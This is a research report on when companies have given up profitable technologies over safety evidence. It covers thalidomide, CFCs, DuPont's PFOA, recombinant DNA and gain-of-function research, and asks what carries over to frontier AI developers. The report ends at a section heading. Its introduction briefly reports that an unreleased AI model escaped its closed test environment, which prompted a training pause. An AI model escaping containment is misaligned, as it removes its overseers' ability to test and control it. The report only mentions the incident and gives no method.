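# Why firms have given up profitable technologies over safety evidence, and what carries over to frontier AI

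## Which cases count as giving up a profitable technology over safety

Companies and research fields have occasionally stopped making, selling or studying something valuable after evidence that it was dangerous. The German drug maker Grünenthal withdrew the sedative thalidomide from its home market in November 1961, after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. The American chemical company DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerator and spray-can chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Other firms had comparable evidence and carried on for decades. This report covers why some stopped and others did not, and how much of that applies to the companies that now build the most capable AI.

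Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. A developer first trains such a model on a very large body of text and other data, a stage called pretraining, and later sells access to the model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are two leading developers.

OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. On 30 November, eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing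 AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that the company would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible.

Older industries offer the only long record of firms deciding whether to give up a profitable technology over safety, and people already draw on it. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, asks whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example. But *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a research report on protest against AI, treats it as unclear whether history holds any relevant analogues. The answer depends largely on which cases one counts.

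### Three tests

A case counts only if it meets three conditions. First, the technology made money, or the people who would sell it confidently expected it to. Second, safety evidence, meaning findings that a product harms or would harm people or the environment, existed before the firm decided to give the technology up. Third, the firm could have continued with it.

The profit test excludes products that were already failing. A firm that drops a loss-making product after a bad safety report gives up no profit, and may welcome the excuse. The test counts only income to whoever makes the decision, which is much narrower than value to the world. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit of geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, but no firm would have earned that sum as revenue.

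To meet the evidence test, the safety findings must predate the firm's decision, since a company that closes a plant to save money can later claim it did so for safety. The findings must also be about the technology the firm gave up, and an accident with a similar technology is weaker grounds. They don't have to amount to proof, so a first report from one doctor counts as safety evidence, though weak evidence.

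The hardest test to apply is whether a firm chose to stop, because firms seldom decide free of outside pressure. A firm passes if the law and its finances would have allowed it to continue on the day it decided to stop. Fear of future regulation, including a threatened ban, counts as a cause of stopping and does not disqualify the case. If it did, hardly any case would remain, and DuPont's would be excluded. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that one DuPont manager thought in 1986 that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

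AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* uses a different rule. It collects "resisted technological temptations", cases in which worries about harm outweighed a large incentive, provided the harm would not soon fall on whoever was deciding. That rule seems to exclude a firm that stops for fear of lawsuits, which the three tests include. It also admits technologies that nobody had begun to sell. The cases AI Impacts has investigated are geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It lists CFCs as a plausible case but has not looked into them. The collection is sensible for studying what societies can resist, but too wide for studying firms with revenue to lose.

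### Kinds of stopping

Abandonment is a lasting decision to stop making, selling or developing a product or technology. It is rarer than the famous stories suggest, because several other things can be mistaken for it.

Withdrawal means taking a product off the market immediately, and it need not be permanent. Doctors were using thalidomide, the usual example of a dangerous drug that its maker gave up, from 1965 to treat painful inflammatory attacks in leprosy patients (Wimmelbücker and Kar 2023, *A history of thalidomide in India*). Its maker, Grünenthal, supplied the drug to India free of charge. Regulators in industrialised countries began to approve it again in 1998. Over the longer run, the withdrawal became a restriction to fewer uses.

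CFCs, by contrast, moved from restriction towards an end to production. In the mid-1970s American regulators began to end the use of CFCs as aerosol propellants, which a DuPont position statement called their largest use at the time, but still allowed them in refrigerators and air conditioners. World production stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983, but Maxwell and Briscoe found that by the mid-1980s growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the lost aerosol use. A restriction can therefore leave the total harm about the same. In 1988 DuPont announced a phase-out, in which a firm ends production over years while something else replaces the product.

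A pause, or moratorium, is a halt meant to end on a set date or when a condition is met. The AI delays of 2026 are pauses. Biologists also called a pause in 1974, on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining genetic material from different organisms.

Loss of public funding is a separate case, in which the government stops paying for work that it has not banned and that the people doing it have not chosen to end. The American supersonic airliner ended this way. The American halt to gain-of-function research, which alters viruses or other microbes in ways that may make them more dangerous, was both a pause and a loss of public funding. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) stopped new grants while the government weighed risks and benefits, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function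 Research Projects* (2017) restored them under a new review framework.

Another kind of restraint is never starting, and geoengineering is the largest example. *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 legal essay on Verfassungsblog, defines technological restraint as an indefinite decision not to develop, or at least not to deploy, a technology. Its history includes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. The last group is a poor guide to corporate behaviour because a firm that never starts has no factory to close and no customers to disappoint.

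### The main cases

| Case | Date | Who decided | What was at stake | Profit test | Evidence test | Choice test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide (withdrawal) | 27 November 1961 | Grünenthal | One of the world's best-selling drugs | Passes | Passes | Doubtful: a ban was close |
| CFCs (phase-out) | March 1988 | DuPont | A market of $2.7 billion a year | Passes, on thin margins | Passes | Passes |
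| American supersonic airliner (loss of public funding) | 1970–71 | US Congress | Airline orders for 122 aircraft; 7,500 jobs | Doubtful | Passes | Fails |
| Recombinant DNA (pause) | From July 1974 | Scientists in the field | Promising research, no product | Fails | Doubtful: suspected hazards | Passes |
| Gain-of-function research (pause in public funding) | October 2014 to December 2017 | US government | Research grants | Fails | Doubtful: accidents in other work | Fails for work that needed the grants |

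CFCs fit the criteria best. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, DuPont dominated the market, and company officials thought replacements for the main uses were at least five years away. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, required only that production fall by half by 2000, so DuPont could legally have kept making CFCs. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making them, and the company announced the phase-out three weeks later. Between the refusal and the announcement, a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere. The case is weakest on profit, because Maxwell and Briscoe describe the business as mature and only marginally profitable by then, so DuPont gave up less than the size of the market suggests.

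Thalidomide was clearly profitable, and the evidence of harm was clear, but it is less certain that Grünenthal, its West German manufacturer, gave it up by choice. Companies sold the drug in 46 countries according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a review of its history and effects, and in more than 70 according to a University of Münster report that DW cites. The evidence came too late for at least 10,000 children worldwide who were born with malformations. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* explains that the country had no effective drug laws or oversight at the time, which suggests that Grünenthal had room to continue. But the World Socialist Web Site (2012), a partisan source, reports that the company held out for fear of losing sales and gave way only after officials threatened a ban. Sources also disagree on whether the drug was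 banned or withdrawn. The review says that it was "eventually banned" in November 1961, whereas Grünenthal's *Media Statement* (2021) calls it a withdrawal. Grünenthal could probably have kept selling thalidomide, but only for a short time.

Of the five cases, the supersonic airliner is the most misleading as a story about a firm, because Boeing did not give it up. The Senate rejected a new appropriation in December 1970, and the project ended soon after, according to HistoryLink. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the book *Advice and Dissent*, describes Congress as paying for an aircraft whose makers had only a marginal case that it would compete with ordinary jets. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the government's market estimates, had found "no economic justification" for the programme. The airlines' orders suggest otherwise, so it is arguable whether the case meets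 the profit test. The evidence test has a clear answer, because officials knew about the sonic boom and the engine noise before the project began in 1963.

Recombinant DNA does not qualify, for nearly the opposite reason. The scientists chose to stop, but they had nothing to sell. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as voluntary and universally observed, despite protests from many in the field. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the statement from the meeting that reviewed the pause, said that the techniques had no practical application as yet, though it expected significant ones. Expecting a technique to be useful someday is much weaker than forecasting sales. The evidence was also unusual, because the scientists asked for the halt to find out whether the hazards were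 real.

Gain-of-function research is the weakest example of giving up a profitable technology over safety. Government laboratories had a series of safety incidents in 2014, but Burki points out that none of the widely publicised ones involved gain-of-function work. The researchers had no product at stake, and the agency that paid them made the decision.

Only DuPont and perhaps Grünenthal pass the tests when they are applied strictly, and two firms are too few to support a general rule. The other cases are still useful because they help separate causes that were combined in DuPont's case. In the recombinant DNA case, people stopped without a ban or a market, while the airliner's fate depended on public money, whatever its maker wanted. These cases can show how a cause works, but not that it would outweigh a large income.

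### The causes

Safety evidence, which can range from a single case report to a controlled trial, is both a criterion for counting a case and a cause of the firm's decision to give up the technology. Evidence informs a firm, but it changes what the firm does only if the managers care about the harm for its own sake or the findings reach someone who can make it expensive to continue.

Regulation is the most direct way to make a firm give up a profitable technology. A government can ban a product, limit its output or attach conditions to its sale, and the prospect of such rules may lead a firm to act before they exist. Liability is the duty to pay for harm caused, which courts enforce or the parties settle between themselves. Payment tends to come late. Thalidomide's victims were still struggling for compensation in the early 1970s, a decade after the drug's withdrawal, so liability can influence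 the original decision only if the firm expects to have to pay.

Reputation loss is the trade, staff or investment a firm loses because people think worse of it, apart from fines and damages. It can harm a firm sooner than a court case would. The World Socialist Web Site reports that thalidomide sales fell sharply after doctors voiced doubts about the drug in the magazine *Der Spiegel* in August 1961, three months before its withdrawal.

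The cases bring in two more causes. One is whether the firm has a substitute, meaning another product it could sell to meet the same need. DuPont had candidates to replace its CFCs and expected them to sell at much higher prices, so it could gain a new business from the phase-out. The histories mention no such substitute for Grünenthal.

Rival producers, meaning other firms or countries able to supply what one firm gives up, usually give that firm a reason to carry on. If they fill the gap, the firm loses its income and the harm continues. In 1988 The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported one man's suspicion that other companies would go on making CFCs if DuPont and others stopped. The US government kept funding its own airliner through several bad reviews because it feared competition from British, French and Soviet ones. ABC News reports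 Amodei's estimate that American AI companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Fountain calls the result a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. The biologists of 1974 avoided the problem by stopping together, when none of them had a product to lose.

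## When stopping pays a firm, and how to tell what decided it

Evidence, liability, regulation, reputation and substitutes usually act on a firm at the same time. The simplest way to see how they combine is to suppose that the firm cares only about money, and to ask when it would lose less by stopping than by carrying on. Such a firm stops when

lost profit − substitute's earnings < expected liability + expected extra cost of a forced exit + reputation loss

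An expected cost is a cost multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The left side is what the firm gives up by stopping, and the right side is what it avoids.

Liability here means only the liability that a firm can still avoid by stopping. It excludes damages for harm from products already sold, which the firm may owe whether or not it stops. The extra cost of a forced exit is what the firm loses by leaving on a government's schedule instead of its own, with unsold stock, idle plant and customers who have already gone elsewhere. Every amount must be in today's money, because a payment due in thirty years matters far less to a firm than one due next year.

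In this invented example, amounts are in millions of dollars. A product will earn its maker 500 over its remaining life, and a substitute would earn 300. If victims sue successfully, the firm will pay 1,500. If the government later forces the firm to stop selling the product, stopping will cost 200 more than it would now. For simplicity, reputation loss is zero. New evidence raises the chance of a successful lawsuit from 2% to 10%, and the chance of a forced exit from 5% to 30%.

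| | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Profit given up, less the substitute's earnings | 200 | 200 |
| Expected liability | 30 | 150 |
| Expected extra cost of a forced exit | 10 | 60 |
| Total expected cost of carrying on | 40 | 210 |
| What the firm does | Carries on | Stops |

The evidence changed the odds but not the amounts. Without the substitute, stopping would mean giving up the full 500 to avoid an expected cost of 210, so the firm would carry on. Even with the substitute, the margin is thin. If the managers put the chance of liability at 9% instead of 10%, the expected cost would be 195 and production would continue. Nobody can estimate such odds to within a percentage point, so the inequality is better for showing whether a cause makes stopping more or less likely than for predicting when a firm will stop.

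### DuPont and PFOA

The most thorough attempt to quantify such a choice concerns a firm that carried on. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026; first a working paper in 2017) examines DuPont's use of perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which the company called C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a West Virginia plant from 1951 to 2013. Lawsuits had made thousands of DuPont's internal documents public, and Shapira and Zingales used them to reconstruct the decision as executives faced it.

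DuPont's chief toxicologist found by the early 1960s that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, and in 1979 the company's laboratory reported that it killed dogs. By then DuPont also knew that the chemical built up in the body and did not break down. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, told it about a study in which the fetuses of exposed rats had developed eye defects. DuPont monitored seven pregnant workers, found PFOA in umbilical cord blood, and learned that two of the seven babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. It moved women out of the PFOA unit but did not alert the authorities or the neighbouring towns. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from around the plant, and some samples contained PFOA.

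In May 1984, DuPont executives met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it and pay to cut emissions, or keep using it without paying to cut them. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they feared that stopping would hurt a very profitable business. DuPont took the third option. Emissions rose from an estimated 37,000 pounds in 1984 to 86,806 pounds in 1999, according to the campaign group EWG (2003).

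DuPont thought the danger was smaller than this sequence suggests. A memo written the day after the meeting recorded a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low levels. In internal slides, DuPont (1987) classed it as moderately toxic and not a cause of birth defects, and listed no exposure limit for the public. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that senior people consciously decided to harm anyone. The company knew that a persistent, toxic chemical was in the drinking water but not what small doses would do to the people who drank it, and it chose not to find out. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects, executives ultimately refused, preferring to "do the study after we are sued".

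### What the sums showed

Shapira and Zingales converted every amount to its value in 1984. The profits at stake came to about $1.1 billion, based on DuPont's estimate that replacing PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million a year at risk. An incinerator to cut emissions would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in all.

To price the harm, they estimated the extra cases of disease among the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts. They counted six diseases that an independent science panel later linked to PFOA, and estimated 21 more kidney cancers a year. They added up the medical costs and valued each life lost at $3.6 million. The total leaves out all environmental damage and everyone who lived further away, but it still came to $369 million, far more than the incinerator would have cost society.

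Preventing pollution was not profitable for DuPont. The company eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and health studies, but most of that money fell due in 2005 and 2017. At the paper's 9.8% interest rate, a dollar payable in 2017 was worth less than five cents in 1984, and the whole bill was worth about $100 million. Spending $19 million to avoid that bill made financial sense only if the chance of having to pay it was above 19%. If the penalties had come ten years sooner, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the break-even chance would have fallen to 7.4%.

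The 19% is Shapira and Zingales's break-even figure. Dyrud (2023), in *Better Living through Chemistry?*, a teaching case for engineers, says DuPont based its decision on a 19% chance of detection, but no such estimate by the company has come to light. Shapira and Zingales argue that executives would have guessed lower, and point to four pieces of bad luck that exposed DuPont. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case, and careless emails survived on company servers. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The lawyers then spent settlement money on a health study of the whole community. If each event had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

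That argument gives only the odds of DuPont being found out the way it was, but executives had to worry about every way they could be found out. The enforcement record is better evidence that a firm keeping quiet in 1984 could reasonably expect to get away with it. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered chemical companies a partial amnesty in 1991, they sent in 11,000 reports of risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years.

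The study assumes no reputation loss, and any such loss would lower the break-even chance. It also assumes DuPont could have avoided the full $100 million, although the company had already been emitting PFOA for decades. The people at the 1984 meeting recognized this and defined the liability that mattered as "the incremental liability from this point on". If half the eventual bill was for earlier emissions, the break-even chance doubles to about 38%.

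The 19% also applies only to the incinerator. Stopping altogether would have meant giving up $1.1 billion to avoid losing at most $100 million, so it would not have paid even if DuPont had been certain of getting caught. A good substitute could have changed that, and DuPont had one for part of its production. In an internal memo, *C-8 Environmental Status*, Raines (1983) reported that another chemical would replace PFOA in one process and drastically cut what the plant discharged into the river. For the rest of the business, stopping would still have meant giving up roughly eleven times what it could save.

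A firm can also shrink the right side itself, as DuPont did by keeping its evidence private. One of its lawyers ran workshops on what employees should not write down about PFOA, and executives who received a 1994 memo on the chemical's effects had to return their numbered copies for shredding. DuPont also moved liability to another company when it put its fluorochemical plants into a new firm, Chemours, in 2015. According to The Intercept's *DuPont May Dodge Toxic Lawsuits by Pulling a Disappearing Act* (2016), Chemours took on 62% of DuPont's environmental liabilities, along with businesses that made 19% of DuPont's sales. The judge in the PFOA cases warned that this would not necessarily protect DuPont.

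### What makes a cause decisive

A cause is decisive if, without it, the firm would not have stopped when it did. Lawyers call this the but-for test.

More than one cause can be decisive. In the invented example, the firm stops because continuing has an expected cost of 210 and stopping would cost 200. The expected cost of continuing would fall to 40 without the evidence, 150 without the threat of a forced exit, and 60 without liability. Without the substitute, stopping would cost 500. The firm would carry on in each case, so all four causes were decisive. It makes no sense to ask whether the substitute mattered more than the lawsuits, or to give each a percentage of the credit, because none would have been enough without the others. Historians who argue over whether science or self-interest ended a product may both be right.

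The test can also miss causes that mattered. Suppose the firm faced a liability of 3,000 and an extra cost of 1,000 if forced out, with the same chances of 10% and 30%. Each threat now has an expected cost of 300, which is enough to make the firm stop. The firm would still stop if it faced only one of them, so the test counts neither as decisive, although together they explain the decision. In such cases, the firm had two sufficient reasons to stop.

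The timing of an exit matters too. If a lawsuit makes a firm leave ten years earlier than it otherwise would have, the lawsuit decided the date, and ten more years of sales could have done a great deal of harm.

### Four practical checks

Nobody can rerun history with one cause removed. Historians have to rely on indirect signs, and four are especially useful.

Timing is the easiest clue to check. If a firm held damaging evidence for twenty years and stopped a month after a court ruling, the evidence alone did not decide the date. But several possible causes often occur close together. DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013, shortly after the science panel linked it to disease and two years before an EPA deadline, and it had a replacement chemical, GenX. Evidence, liability, regulation or the substitute could explain that timing. Timing is even harder to interpret when a firm acts on rules it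 expects but that don't yet exist.

A second check is to compare rivals that had the same evidence. 3M made PFOA and shared its animal studies with DuPont, yet when 3M announced it would stop making the chemical, DuPont began making its own. The two companies had much the same findings and did opposite things, so the findings alone can't have been enough to make 3M stop. But the comparison is imperfect because no two firms have the same amount to lose. 3M sold PFOA, whereas DuPont needed it to make Teflon.

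Comparing a company's private records with the reasons it gives in public can expose a motive it would rather not admit. Dyrud describes answers that DuPont's publicists prepared for reporters. If asked whether the company had decided to keep using PFOA because of cost, staff were to reply "No". But in the memo on the 1984 meeting, as EWG quotes it, the writer expected the product group to argue that "the business cannot afford it".

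Such records need careful reading, however, because a memo gives one employee's view on one day. The same author predicted that DuPont would eliminate all its PFOA emissions, which is the reverse of what happened. The surviving papers are also a skewed sample, because companies destroy some and opposing lawyers publicise the worst of the rest. DuPont's leading PFOA toxicologist destroyed his notes, and the judge let the jury assume they would have hurt the company.

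The last check is what the firm did next. A company that stops because it believes a product is dangerous should not sell the same product abroad or hand the factory to someone who will keep it running. DuPont's conduct after 1984, when it increased production, fits a company protecting its income. When tests near the plant found more PFOA than its own guideline of 1 part per billion, a team it had set up with the state regulator raised the limit to 150 parts per billion. GenX, the replacement for PFOA, belongs to the same chemical family, and its long-term health effects are still unsettled.

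But later managers often decide a firm's later conduct, and they may face different pressures. That conduct can also fit more than one motive. A firm that has left a market and then calls for a ban may want to protect the public or to stop its rivals from taking its customers.

### Whether conscience counts

This arithmetic leaves out managers who would give up money to avoid hurting others. DuPont had such people, but they did not make the decision about PFOA. The company's doctors favoured halting the chemical's use, and one of its own lawyers complained in an email that the company would rather "save some money" than do what was right.

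Conscience is easy to add to the inequality, as the amount of profit that those in charge would sacrifice to avoid doing harm, but it is much harder to test, since a large enough amount would explain any exit. The best sign of it is that a firm stops before stopping would leave it better off financially. If the firm in the example had left when its expected costs were only 105, it would have given up 95 more than it avoided. Even then, its managers might have overestimated the danger of a lawsuit, so the case for conscience also needs private records in which they judged the risk to be low. Another good sign is that a firm publishes damaging evidence nobody else has, because this invites claims against it.

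Owners can also have moral objections to a profitable practice. Shapira and Zingales think it unlikely, though, that DuPont's shareholders would have voted to stop polluting in 1984, because one large shareholder had too much money at stake and executives would probably not have told the others what they were voting on.

DuPont's environmental reputation is poor evidence either way. Richard Heckert, its chief executive from 1986 to 1989, won praise for ending the production of CFCs, but he had been vice chairman when the company decided to go on emitting PFOA. It looks as if he acted on conscience only when a substitute was available, though he may not have known enough to object to the PFOA decision, since the surviving documents do not show that he or the rest of the board took part in it. *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (Rome 2019) recounts that his successor, Edgar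 Woolard, began in 1989 by calling for a new "corporate environmentalism". Using resources more efficiently later saved DuPont billions of dollars, but over the following decade the company still did not install the $1 million incinerator.

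## Safety evidence: thalidomide and other withdrawn drugs

DuPont could argue that its early evidence against PFOA, which came from animals, was weak. If weak evidence is why firms carry on, firms with stronger evidence should stop sooner. Medicines are a good test of this because medical researchers have scales for ranking evidence of harm, and hundreds of drugs have left the market over safety.

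### Grades of evidence

Most of the evidence a firm receives falls into one of five grades. In a case report, a doctor describes a patient who came to harm after using a product. One case rarely proves much, because people fall ill for many reasons. A cluster is a group of similar cases that share a place, a period or a product, and it carries more weight if the illness is normally rare. A known mechanism is an account of how the product causes harm, usually from chemistry or animal experiments. A statistical association means that the harm is more common among people who used the product than among comparable people who did not. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign who gets the product, so any large difference between the groups is hard to explain any other way.

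The ranking of evidence is not fixed. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) grades drug withdrawals on the Oxford scale, which ranks reasoning from a mechanism below case reports. A process that works in theory or in rats may not happen in people, but a mechanism can be very persuasive once there are cases for it to explain. Evidence of the top grade is sometimes impossible to get, because nobody could ethically give randomly chosen pregnant women a drug suspected of causing birth defects. A firm that insisted on a trial before withdrawing such a drug would never have to withdraw it.

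Harm can also be either observed, meaning it has already happened to particular people, or predicted, meaning the findings imply it will happen, as when a chemical that damages rats turns up in drinking water. A prediction can come early enough to prevent the harm, but it is easier for a firm to argue that predicted harm will never happen. Thalidomide's maker faced observed harm twice and responded very differently each time.

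### A sedative sold as harmless

Two researchers at Grünenthal, a family firm that had grown by making penicillin, synthesised thalidomide in 1954. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, mice survived more than 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, whereas 300 milligrams per kilogram of a common barbiturate killed half of them. The researchers took this as a sign of extremely low toxicity. But thalidomide barely dissolves in water, and they never measured how much of it reached the animals' blood. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British licensee, Distillers, later found that a finely ground form in sugar solution, similar to a syrup Grünenthal had just begun selling for children, was highly toxic to mice.

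Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before people took it. Grünenthal maintains that its tests met the standards of the time, as *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* notes. *The History of Thalidomide* calls them superficial even by those standards, and points out that the developer of another sedative, meprobamate, had already bred treated rats and examined their young. The same test might not have revealed thalidomide's effect on limbs, because damaged rat fetuses usually die in the womb, but the litters would probably have been unusually small, which would have been a warning.

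Thalidomide first went on sale in late 1956 as an ingredient of a cold remedy, then on its own as Contergan in autumn 1957. West Germans could buy it without a prescription. *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy* (Ruthenberg, 2016) reports that the law barred firms from advertising sedatives to the public, so Grünenthal sent about 50,000 experts recommendations to use the drug for sleeplessness, fear, nervousness, menopausal problems and much else. DW's *Thalidomide survivors still struggle 60 years on* (2021) quotes the claim that it was "as harmless as a sugar cookie" and adds that people were advised to take it for nausea in pregnancy. The marketing drew on a study of breastfeeding women, not pregnant women.

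By the spring of 1960, Contergan was the country's most popular sleeping pill and its best-selling medicine after aspirin (Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm, *Contergan*, 2017). In the winter of 1960 it brought in more than a million marks a month, almost half of Grünenthal's turnover. The firm's staff grew from 900 in 1959 to 1,300 in 1961. Its head of research, Heinrich Mückter, received at least 1% of the profits from product sales. He earned more than 1.9 million marks this way between 1951 and 1961 (Frank, Groß and Biermanns, *Before thalidomide*, 2026). That sum covers all the firm's products, but by 1960 Contergan was the largest of them.

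### Two years of nerve damage

From April 1959, doctors and pharmacists told Grünenthal's representatives about patients with abnormally cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness. That October, a neurologist named Voss asked the firm whether Contergan could damage nerves, because three of his patients had developed nerve inflammation after taking it for a year. Grünenthal falsely replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice".

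Voss presented his cases at a congress in Düsseldorf on 30 April 1960. Two weeks earlier, Mückter had noted in an internal document that reports of the drug's side effects were increasing and that some doctors and pharmacists wanted it to be prescription-only. "Everything must be done to avoid prescription enforcement", he wrote, since over-the-counter sales already made up a substantial part of turnover. When another neurologist, Frenkel, submitted a paper on 20 patients, company representatives tried to persuade him to withdraw or delay it. He refused, but the paper did not appear until May 1961, for reasons that remain unclear. By then, a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, had described four cases in the *British Medical Journal*. Florence's patients improved after they stopped taking the drug but did not fully recover.

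By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases, and Grünenthal finally took steps to make Contergan prescription-only. Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm write that West Germany's first drug law, due to take effect within months, had also sped up the change.

Prosecutors later accused the firm's executives of lying to doctors and paying others to write favourable reports. The Sydney Morning Herald reported that the nine defendants denied this and said they had acted promptly and responsibly once they learned of the danger. Mückter's memo and the reply to Voss make their account hard to believe.

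Grünenthal could delay acting on reports of harm partly because doctors usually sent them only to the manufacturer and thought it improper to alarm the public. Each doctor knew of a few cases and only the firm knew of them all, so the cluster did little to force a decision. The historian Anne Crumbach, whose work Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm summarise, argues that a company could delay the news only because of this custom.

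### The warnings about birth defects

The first known victim was the daughter of a Grünenthal employee who had given his pregnant wife samples of the drug. She was born without ears at Christmas 1956, and nobody connected this to the drug. From 1959 German doctors began to see babies with phocomelia, a condition in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. It was so rare that most of the doctors had never seen a case. Two such children were born in the same small town on consecutive days in February 1960.

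The cause was hard to find because doctors had to rely on what mothers remembered taking. One mother gave the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz a list of ten drugs but left out Contergan, which contained thalidomide. Thalidomide was also an undisclosed ingredient in some other medicines. By August 1961 a paediatrician named Weicker had detailed records of 20 cases, five of which mentioned Contergan. He did not pursue the link because someone had told him, wrongly, that Americans used thalidomide widely and had no such cases.

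In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride suspected thalidomide sooner. Between 4 May and 8 June 1961 he delivered three babies with similar malformed limbs, at a hospital where he had never seen a case before. The only drug common to the mothers' notes was thalidomide, sold locally as Distaval. McBride persuaded the hospital to stop using it on 13 June and told Distillers' Australian representatives, who promised to inform London. He also asked a professor of pharmacology to test the drug on animals, but the professor thought the evidence too weak to justify the expense. Distillers' London office received McBride's report on 21 November, more than five months after he first suspected the drug.

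That November, Lenz reached the same conclusion after visiting two more families in which the mother had taken Contergan. At Lenz's prompting, Weicker rechecked his own records and found 34 cases with positive evidence of thalidomide use. Lenz telephoned Mückter on 15 November and sent the firm a registered letter the next day. On Sunday 26 November the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* reported his suspicion, and on Monday the firm withdrew Contergan from the market. A few accounts date the withdrawal to the Sunday.

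Better evidence came later. In a letter published in *The Lancet* on 16 December, McBride reported severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, whereas about 1.5% of all babies have some abnormality. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, found the new malformation in 0.17% of Hamburg newborns and no rise in other malformations. Somers produced deformed limbs in rabbits in April 1962. That same month Josef Warkany, probably the leading expert on the causes of birth defects, still doubted that thalidomide was to blame, because some women who took it had healthy babies. Those babies were unharmed because the drug does its damage only between about the fifth and seventh weeks after a woman's last period. Warkany thought the real proof was that the epidemic ended after the drug was withdrawn.

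### What decided the withdrawal

| | Nerve damage | Birth defects |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to Grünenthal | April 1959 | 15 November 1961 |
| Cases known when it acted | At least 1,300 | 34 in Weicker's collection, plus others |
| Grade of evidence | Cluster of cases | Cluster of cases |
| What it did | Sought prescription-only status, May 1961 | Withdrew the drug, 27 November 1961 |
| Time taken | About two years | Twelve days |

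The strength of the evidence does not explain the difference. Grünenthal had clusters of cases both times, and the nerve damage cluster, which it resisted, was far larger. How quickly it acted in November is somewhat disputed, because historians still argue about when the company first knew that thalidomide harmed the unborn. The delay was over five months if counted from McBride's warning to its Australian distributor. That is still much shorter than the two years in the nerve damage case, and the firm never withdrew the drug over nerve damage.

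Nerve damage from thalidomide mostly affected adults who had taken the drug for months, so a firm could treat it as a side effect for doctors to manage, and a prescription requirement was at least a plausible remedy. But a single tablet taken in early pregnancy could deform a child. Warning pregnant women would have been a poor safeguard, since many don't yet know they are pregnant in the weeks when the drug can cause deformities.

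*Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022) describes a disagreement over whether Lenz's warning or the newspaper article caused the withdrawal, but does not settle it. The sequence of events suggests that both were probably decisive for the date. *Der Spiegel* told a wide readership about the nerve damage in August 1961, and Grünenthal kept selling the drug. In November the firm continued selling it for eleven days after receiving Lenz's evidence, which had not yet been publicized. It stopped within a day of the birth defects becoming public. Nobody can say how much longer the drug would otherwise have stayed on sale. The firm had had Lenz's evidence for only eleven days and had promised to send people to see him, so it might have withdrawn the drug in December without any article.

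The fall in sales that the World Socialist Web Site reports is a weaker explanation. Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm cite company figures of about 700,000 daily users in October 1960 and about a million a year later. They add that the *Spiegel* article started no debate outside the profession. Sales may have dipped when prescriptions became compulsory, but customers do not seem to have been abandoning the drug before November.

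The effect of the threatened ban is harder to judge. Officials reportedly made the threat just before the withdrawal, at about the same time as the press report, so timing can't separate the effects of the two. The new drug law was only months old, and Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm write that officials' inexperience with it delayed a ban. Grünenthal could perhaps have kept selling the drug for some weeks by refusing to withdraw it, but newspaper readers now associated it with deformed babies.

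### The same evidence in other countries

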